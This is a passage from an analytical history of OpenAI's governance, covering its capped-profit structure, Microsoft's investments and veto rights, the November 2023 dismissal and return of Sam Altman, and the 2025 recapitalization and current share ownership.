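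*So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020) compared OpenAI's cap on investor returns to the return from investing early in a very successful company. Such returns are rare, but OpenAI eventually became such a company. A headline on the news aggregator Ground News, *Michigan’s $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*, describes a 100-fold gain.

OpenAI justified the cap by the outcome in the last row of the table. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. In an ordinary company, the shareholders would own all of that value, and if AGI could do most of the world's work, a small group might collect much of the world's income. The cap would instead send most of the value to a charity. The structure also let OpenAI offer recruits something like start-up shares, which a nonprofit could not do. In October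 2022, Altman texted Musk that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity", and that the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

Critics were more concerned with the first two rows. TechCrunch reported fears that OpenAI would become no different from other AI start-ups. Investors far below the cap have the same interest in higher revenue as any shareholder, and OpenAI's investors would be far below it for years, including the years in which the company decided what to publish and whom to work with.

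The cap also applied to each dollar invested, so the total that investors could take grew whenever OpenAI raised more money. In early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the investment, so OpenAI had kept its promise of lower multiples, but the total was still very large for one investor. GeekWire reported that a footnote in the Microsoft memo containing this figure also provided for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double in four years and pass 100 times the original investment in about fifteen.

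Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had reached a similar view before the first deal. On 14 July 2019 she wrote to colleagues that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably by market value, so she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it cloud computing than from its capped investment. GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from the Musk case.

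Hood's second point is more serious. The cap was a reasonable safeguard against investors collecting unlimited profits from AGI, but it did not limit what Microsoft earned from Azure or from products built with OpenAI's models. It also did not limit an investor's influence over OpenAI's decisions, which was more relevant to the founders' original worry about control.

### Why Microsoft changed its mind

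For years Microsoft had treated OpenAI mainly as a way to promote Azure. Hours after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, because Amazon's cloud business "seems to have sneaked in there". OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud at the time, and Microsoft won the account in 2016.

Microsoft became less willing to provide computing when OpenAI needed more of it. In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for its Dota 2 project. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, concluded that the cost made the request "a non-starter" and wrote that he would not "take a complete bath" for the publicity. OpenAI went to Google instead.

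By early 2018 Scott was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* recounts that he was also "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". His main worry about refusing OpenAI was that it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure as it left.

That March, Scott heard about the planned commercial company and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote in an email that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". He testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI had the right to pursue the plan, and that the donor he had in mind was Hoffman. His concern eased when he learned that Hoffman was investing. This explanation is plausible, but the email still shows that a senior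 Microsoft executive saw the conflict with OpenAI's original purpose more than a year before Microsoft invested.

Fifteen months later, Scott wanted Microsoft to invest because he worried that it had fallen behind Google. In June 2019 he sent Nadella and Bill Gates a four-page email headed "thoughts on OpenAI", which became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. He wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain interested him because of "the scale of their ambition" (Fortune (2024)). He admitted that he had at first been "highly dismissive" of their work, but according to Quartz, he "got very, very worried" when he studied the differences between Google and Microsoft in training models. Google's autocomplete in Gmail was getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft's researchers were very capable but had been too limited in their ambitions, and that the company was "multiple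 years behind the competition" in machine learning, as The Decoder reports.

Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain "why I want us to do this". That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion. In their memo, Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and that without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make its own programme "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what data centres to build, as Google's own researchers already did for Google.

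According to Nadella's deposition, Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

Musk's lawyers selected many of these documents to support their case, so they are not a neutral set. But the June 2019 email came out in a separate lawsuit two years before the trial, and Scott wrote it to persuade his superiors. The email is strong evidence that Microsoft invested because it feared Google's lead, much as OpenAI's founders had.

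By 2022 Microsoft was also worried about OpenAI. In an April email about investing another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built the personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, which ended up with the more valuable business. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* treats the email as proof that Microsoft invested to survive. That may be true of the 2023 deal, but Nadella wrote the email almost three years after the first investment, when Microsoft already depended on OpenAI.

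### What Microsoft received

Microsoft announced its first deal with OpenAI on 22 July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP, that the two companies would develop supercomputers together, and that OpenAI would train and run its models on Azure. Microsoft would also be the "preferred partner" for selling OpenAI's technology.

Two days later, Brockman defended the arrangement to Fortune (2019), saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. Microsoft's rights covered only technology short of AGI. He described Microsoft's stake as significant but less than a majority.

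The contracts gave Microsoft more than the announcement suggested. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, later examined them. Most of the terms below come from its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) and from GeekWire's account of the exhibits.

| Date | Microsoft's commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for another $1 billion | Azure becomes the exclusive cloud; Microsoft alone may sell new technology from the partnership; it may appoint a director of the nonprofit |
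| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | OpenAI gains some rights to sell the technology itself |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | The agreement runs for about eight years, until 2030; Microsoft no longer has the right to appoint a director |

Microsoft never used its right to appoint a director, but its power to block decisions was more important. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. These decisions included changing the company's structure, paying the partners, merging and closing down. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none of them could go ahead without its approval.

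Microsoft could therefore have both the minority stake Brockman described and an effective veto, because the approvals depended on how much each partner had paid in, not on its share of the profits. If Microsoft's full $1 billion counted towards the 85%, all the other partners had contributed only about $176 million. Microsoft's share of the capital later reached 98% at one point, according to Michael Wetter, its head of corporate development.

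Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That suggests Microsoft did not use its veto to run OpenAI, although managers who know an investor can refuse a plan may never propose it. Musk's lawyers argued that the rights amounted to control, but the jury did not have to decide this either.

Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which meant that OpenAI kept the same rights for itself but could not give them to a third company. The licence excluded AGI, under a clause that later became a major source of dispute. In September 2020 the companies announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on the first supercomputer they built together. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. At a meeting the next month,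 Nadella and other executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and he told them to give Musk's view some thought.

OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose the March 2021 investment until January 2023, so the public could not have known how quickly the relationship was growing. While negotiating the investment, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

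### How much was cash

Microsoft committed a total of $13 billion to OpenAI in the three deals. In its quarterly report for September 2024, Microsoft still described the sum as "total funding commitments", and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cites that wording in its study of such deals. Bloomberg writes that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion through early 2023. Microsoft had promised that amount by then but may not have paid all of it.

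Much of the money also came back to Microsoft. In 2019 Fortune noted that OpenAI might spend part of the first billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) found that such partnerships required AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud, which it calls "circular spending". The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, a rival AI developer. It combines its findings to protect confidential information, so it does not give the exact share for OpenAI.

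Suppose Microsoft invests $1 billion and OpenAI spends $700 million of it on Azure. Microsoft still has a claim on profits based on the full $1 billion, but $700 million has returned to it as revenue. Its cost is the remaining $300 million plus whatever it spends on providing the computing. The $700 million is useful to OpenAI only as long as OpenAI wants what Azure offers, and OpenAI cannot use it to build up a second supplier.

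At the trial, Nadella called the partnership a "win-win" in which Microsoft had taken "all the risk", according to Courthouse News. This was an exaggeration, because Khosla and Hoffman's foundation had also invested, and the FTC points out that circular spending can reduce what a cloud company stands to lose. But Microsoft's exposure was much larger than its shareholding. Wetter put its total spending related to OpenAI at more than $100 billion by June 2026, including hosting and data centres, which are hard to pay for if their main customer fails.

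OpenAI and Microsoft also each paid the other a share of revenue. The CMA confirms this but does not give the rates. A summary on Ground News puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at 20%. If that rate applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, about $2 billion in 2023, Microsoft would have received roughly $400 million that year. These payments were separate from the capped return on Microsoft's shares.

### A stronger rival to Google

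On one reading, OpenAI did what its founders intended and found a partner big enough to help it compete with Google. Microsoft's first $1 billion was more than seven times the total donors gave OpenAI from 2016 to 2020. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built the supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Neither company looked able to match Google on its own. OpenAI had the researchers but could not pay for the computers they needed. Microsoft could, but Scott judged that it was years behind in using them. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. He told the jury that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI. That isn't quite right, since Altman reported interest from several corporations in 2018, but there is no sign in the emails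 that any of them offered a billion dollars.

The CMA found that OpenAI also kept control over its research, deciding which models to develop and what to study, and that the nonprofit managed the company's daily business. The nonprofit structure left OpenAI with more control than Musk's proposed merger with Tesla would have, since Tesla would have owned the laboratory outright.

### A second company with a hold over AGI

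The same documents support a less favourable reading, that OpenAI tried to prevent one giant from controlling AGI but helped another into a similar position. Scott's memo is the best evidence. If building a programme without OpenAI would have been slow and risky, the partnership gave Microsoft technology and experience it could not easily have obtained elsewhere. It also gave Microsoft a licence that no other outside company could have.

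Gates's alternative might even have produced more competition. If Microsoft had kept its computing power for its own teams, Google, Microsoft and a smaller OpenAI might eventually have been three independent developers, whereas the partnership tied two of them together. But Microsoft's own laboratory might have taken many years to reach the frontier, if it ever did, and OpenAI might not have stayed there without Microsoft's money. In the short term, the partnership probably challenged Google more than two separate efforts would have.

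It is harder to judge how much power Microsoft gained over OpenAI. The CMA concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The CMA based its finding that Microsoft lacked control partly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Those changes had not yet happened in 2023, when OpenAI still had to run all its models on Azure, so the decision is weaker evidence that Microsoft lacked control in the earlier period.

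Microsoft influenced OpenAI's priorities well before ChatGPT succeeded. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's products and partnerships in 2022, wrote in her notes that the goal people mentioned most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify the next investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales to businesses, although three years earlier it had planned to leave commercial products until after AGI.

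According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Musk testified that he had been willing to accept a for-profit arm with limited profits on the condition that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog". The revenue target looks like an example of what he wanted to avoid. But OpenAI's leaders wanted the next $10 billion to pursue their own research, and $100 million in revenue was a modest condition for it. Nothing in Murati's account suggests that Microsoft told OpenAI which models to build.

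Microsoft had become dependent as well. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" and testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" by leaving much of its core AI development to another company. Cutting off OpenAI's computing would have damaged the source of Microsoft's own AI products. This gave OpenAI some protection it had lacked in 2016, when Microsoft could have withdrawn a much smaller donation of computing with almost no harm to itself.

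The protection depended on Microsoft continuing to need OpenAI, which had few alternatives if Microsoft stopped. On balance, the partnership strengthened OpenAI considerably as a rival to Google but made it less independent. Microsoft supplied the computers, could block a change in the company's structure and had the only outside licence to the technology, though it did not own AGI or direct the research towards it. OpenAI had accepted these conditions knowingly, and in January 2023 it extended the partnership until 2030.

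## The attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The founders had relied on a small board to keep any one person or company from controlling AGI, but the board failed in its attempt to remove the chief executive.

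### The board's powers and members

Investors in start-ups usually take board seats, which let them hire and fire senior managers (Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, 2025). OpenAI's investors had no such control, because the nonprofit's board governed the company. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover.

Under bylaws from 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. They could also dismiss the chief executive without permission from Microsoft or anyone else, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

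The board had six members that November. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The three independent directors, who held no shares in it, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
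| Early 2023 | Nine: the six above, Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd |
| 16 November 2023 | Six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| 17 November 2023 | Four: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Three: Bret Taylor, Larry Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Seven: those three, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

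The board could use its most important power, dismissing the CEO, only because three of its nine directors had left for other reasons. A majority of the remaining six was four, so every director except Altman and Brockman had to agree. Four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

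### The reasons, then and later

In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. The directors gave no example.

Much of the directors' evidence came from two executives, Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever had taken his concerns to Toner, and the independent directors asked him to collect supporting material. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), he also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, by then chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman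 because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Sutskever seriously weakened the memo by relying heavily on what Murati told him without checking it with the other people involved. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go through OpenAI's safety review before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting to Murati what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about this. He later admitted that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

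Murati testified at the 2026 trial that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)).

Toner first explained the decision at length on a podcast in May 2024, which *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* transcribes in part. She gave four examples:

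- Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, in remarks that Fortune (2024) also reported.
- He had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- He had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.
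- After she published a paper in October 2023, he had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

According to GeekWire, Altman described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, although he conceded that he probably had not emailed the board about the launch. OpenAI had offered developers the underlying model since March 2022, so the directors' surprise is better evidence that they were told little than that OpenAI had hidden a breakthrough. Altman controlled the fund until 2024, but he had not put his own money into it and had no financial interest in it. Toner could fairly object that he had not told the board about his control of the fund, but he does not seem to have been hiding a profit.

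Sutskever remembered Toner's paper as praising Anthropic, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to have written it. At one point he, like Altman, supported removing her. But Toner's complaint was about the lies she believed Altman had told to try to get her removed.

The safety processes matter most for the mission, because a board misinformed about precautions cannot judge whether they work. Toner testified at the trial that a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause, led to the dismissal (Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026)). Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)).

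### From Friday to Wednesday

On Thursday evening the directors told Murati that she would be interim chief executive. At about noon on Friday they told Altman that he was dismissed. Murati had told Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned from the company within hours, as did its head of research, Jakub Pachocki.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for shares they would lose. That was almost twice what it had committed to OpenAI since 2019, and averaged about $32 million for each of some 770 employees. Nadella said in his deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst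 outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor.

According to Sutskever, the directors also briefly discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, had left OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but saw practical obstacles. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. Press reports at the time said that Dario Amodei had turned the board down. A merger would have needed Microsoft's approval.

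The crisis could have ended with Microsoft absorbing OpenAI, the laboratory it depended on, or with Anthropic merging with OpenAI, its closest rival. Either outcome would have left one fewer independent developer at the frontier.

On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday employees began signing a letter that accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for everyone, unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new independent directors and resigned in full (Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times'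 *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

Sutskever was one of them. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. He said he changed sides, a move he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, would chair a board with Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. The new board would arrange an investigation of the dismissal. The old directors had won some concessions, but Altman rejoined the board within four months.

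### Why the directors gave way

After Altman and Brockman left the board, it had four members. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three still held a majority, and they could legally have refused to reinstate Altman for as long as they liked.

But the board might soon have controlled a company with hardly any employees. The staff knew how to build the next model, and Microsoft had the computers, licence and money they needed, so if they had moved there, they could have resumed much of their work without the nonprofit. In a podcast interview, Nadella had made a similar point about Microsoft's position: "we are below them, above them and around them". Asked about this at trial, he said he had meant the technology, and that if OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft's part in it would not disappear (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

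Microsoft does not appear to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and Nadella publicly promised to continue the partnership. Microsoft did not need to make a threat, because its offer of jobs made the staff's threat to quit believable. Without that offer, hundreds of people would have needed a new employer with enough chips for their work, and few companies had that many.

The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares from employees at a valuation of $86 billion. The Information reported that the dismissal had put the sale at risk, and later reported that it would go ahead now that Altman was back. Employees who wanted to sell shares therefore had good reason to want Altman reinstated, regardless of what he had told the board. Thrive and other investors were also pressing for his return.

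No one can say how many people signed for the money. Many probably also liked working for Altman, or thought four directors were wrecking a successful laboratory without saying why. Toner later said many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his shares. He has a financial interest in OpenAI, since by 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, but much of his testimony was damaging to Altman.

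Microsoft also influenced the choice of new directors, although it had no seat on the board. Altman texted its executives to ask about candidates, and Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. But GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'* also reports that Smith called Summers "too risky", and Summers joined anyway. Nadella said that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's advice. Even so, Altman was asking OpenAI's largest investor to help choose the people who would supervise him. When asked why none of his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he did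 not think safety was the problem.

### The outside review and Microsoft's observer

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its decision and reasons accurately. It found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI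 board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

The finding on safety is narrow, because the directors could have distrusted what Altman told them about safety procedures, as Toner described, without objecting to any particular product. The finding that his conduct did not require dismissal also leaves open whether dismissing him was wise. Two directors who owed their seats to the agreement that restored Altman oversaw the review, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Outsiders cannot check the review's conclusions against the evidence.

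When Altman returned, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings. *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (Axios, 2024) reports that Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that it was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer needed an observer. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) connected the decision to pressure from competition authorities. Both explanations may be true. Microsoft gave up little, because its influence during the crisis had come from its money, its computers and its offer of jobs, all of which it had used without an observer.

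### Competing explanations of the defeat

Toner and McCauley concluded that a company cannot be trusted to govern itself. Time (2024) quotes their argument in *The Economist* that self-regulation without outside oversight will be "unenforceable", especially "under the pressure of immense profit incentives". On this view, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI only as long as it did not seriously oppose the people who ran and financed it. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* noted in November 2023 that the three directors who lost their seats were all known to worry about AI's dangers. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team he had helped lead, which was researching how to control extremely powerful AI.

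The crisis showed that the directors could not remove a chief executive whose word they no longer trusted. They would have needed the power to remove him in a dispute over safety too. The crisis is weaker evidence about whether they could have stopped a dangerous model or refused an investor's demand, because they had not dismissed Altman for either purpose. The staff might have reacted differently if the board had named a specific danger.

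Nadella blamed the directors' incompetence, calling their handling of the dismissal "amateur city", and testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience. The outcome was also arguably legitimate, since employees are free to leave, nearly all of them rejected the decision, and the directors had given them no reason to accept it. Toner had told executives in a meeting that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This is a defensible reading of the charter, which puts humanity ahead of the company, but it was unlikely to persuade employees to support the dismissal.

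Even a better explanation might not have been enough. Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots, and Sutskever, who had written the memo, both signed the staff letter. They knew the evidence best, and they thought keeping OpenAI together mattered more than removing Altman. The staff were not neutral, because many of them stood to gain from the share sale and OpenAI's largest investor had offered to hire them.

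Others object to the board itself. Four directors, whom nobody outside OpenAI had elected, dismissed its chief executive in secret and within two days were discussing a merger with a rival. Fan and Nguyen criticise the board for conflicts of interest, since D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that arguably competed with ChatGPT. They also argue that the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, made some directors think too much alike. The founders had accepted this risk in 2015, when they planned a board of five.

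The objection is fair, but a chief executive whom no board can dismiss has more power than a board that can dismiss one. Altman testified in 2026 that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". His return did not spread power more widely. The board had three members until March 2024, down from four, and Altman had discussed its membership with Microsoft before the three took their seats.

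## How the profit caps were removed and who controls OpenAI now, 2024–2026

After Altman's return in November 2023, the nonprofit's board could still legally dismiss him, but the crisis had shown how hard that was to do. Less than a year later, OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control. News of the plan broke in September 2024, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and OpenAI published a version of it on 27 December.

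OpenAI's business would become a public benefit corporation, the same form as the company Musk had registered in 2017. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes the announcement that the new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The nonprofit would own shares but have no more say than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough capital and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

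In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the nonprofit might receive a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI at its most recent valuation, $157 billion, but 9% at the $340 billion investors were then discussing.

### The objections and the reversal of May 2025

Two state attorneys general could have gone to court to stop this change, so OpenAI could not easily make it without their agreement. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

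In April 2025 the campaign Not For Private Gain urged them to act in *An Open Letter*. Its organisers include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. The signatories pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is not the same as building it. They argued that control over AGI was so important to this purpose that the nonprofit's directors would breach their duty by giving it up. If that is right, a larger payment to the nonprofit would not have solved the problem.

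A separate group of charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April to protect the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI replied on 15 May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But ten days earlier, OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan that the critics most disliked.

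OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the business would still become a public benefit corporation, but that the nonprofit would keep control of it. Taylor, the board's chairman, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Jennings's office says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta.

OpenAI may also have wanted to guard against a takeover. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against an unsolicited bid from Musk. Giving the nonprofit sole power to appoint directors protects both the mission from investors and the current managers from anyone who wants to replace them.

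OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. In effect, he was claiming that OpenAI no longer needed this safeguard because the concentration its founders feared had not happened.

This argument has some merit, because competition keeps profits down. If several companies build AGI, none is likely to collect much of the world's income. But in that case most of the caps would rarely take effect, and investors would lose little by keeping them. The caps were insurance against one company, perhaps OpenAI, pulling far ahead. The number of competitors in 2025 makes that less likely but does not rule it out. Altman's practical argument was better. He expected to need hundreds of billions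 of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, and ordinary shares are easier to sell than a complicated right to a limited profit.

A week later the campaigners told the attorneys general that it was not enough for the nonprofit to keep control. The old company's operating agreement put the mission before everything else. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may instead weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could therefore appoint directors who were free to put profit first.

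### Who owns OpenAI

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalization that replaced capped profit rights with ordinary shares. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. That implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

| Holder | Share at closing | Approximate value at closing | Estimated share after the March 2026 funding round |
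|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | 23.1% |
| Other investors, and current and former employees | 47% | $235 billion | 40.3% |
| Buyers of new shares in March 2026 | none | none | 14.3% |

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that this reduced the Foundation's share to 22.3%, if the company issued new shares for the whole amount. The other figures in the last column use the same assumption and put all the buyers in a separate group, even if some already held shares. Although the Foundation's share shrank, its stake rose to about $190 billion because the company was worth more.

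The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI says the Foundation would get "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

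### What the nonprofit gave up

Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company, plus the right to any profit above the caps. Whether exchanging these for a 26% stake was good for the nonprofit depends mainly on how successful OpenAI becomes.

Suppose OpenAI eventually distributes either $500 billion or $10 trillion, in today's money, to everyone with a claim on it. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would receive 2% until investors and employees had reached their caps, and everything after that. OpenAI never disclosed the total of those caps, so this example assumes a single combined cap of $1 trillion.

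| What the nonprofit receives | If OpenAI is worth $500 billion | If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion | Undisclosed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With profit caps | $10 billion | $9 trillion | Total of the caps (assumed to be $1 trillion); the nonprofit's share below them (reported as about 2%) |
| With 26% of the ordinary shares | $130 billion | $2.6 trillion | None, but new share issues reduce the 26% |
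| From the warrant | Nothing | Unknown | Number of shares and exact purchase price |

If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth 13 times what it would have received under the profit caps. If OpenAI is worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion under the caps, more than three times the value of its 26% stake. The warrant would have to raise that stake to 90% to match this amount.

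On these assumptions, if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion, the Foundation gets less than it would have under the caps. Its warrant does nothing to offset that loss until the company is worth about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI has issued many new shares by then.

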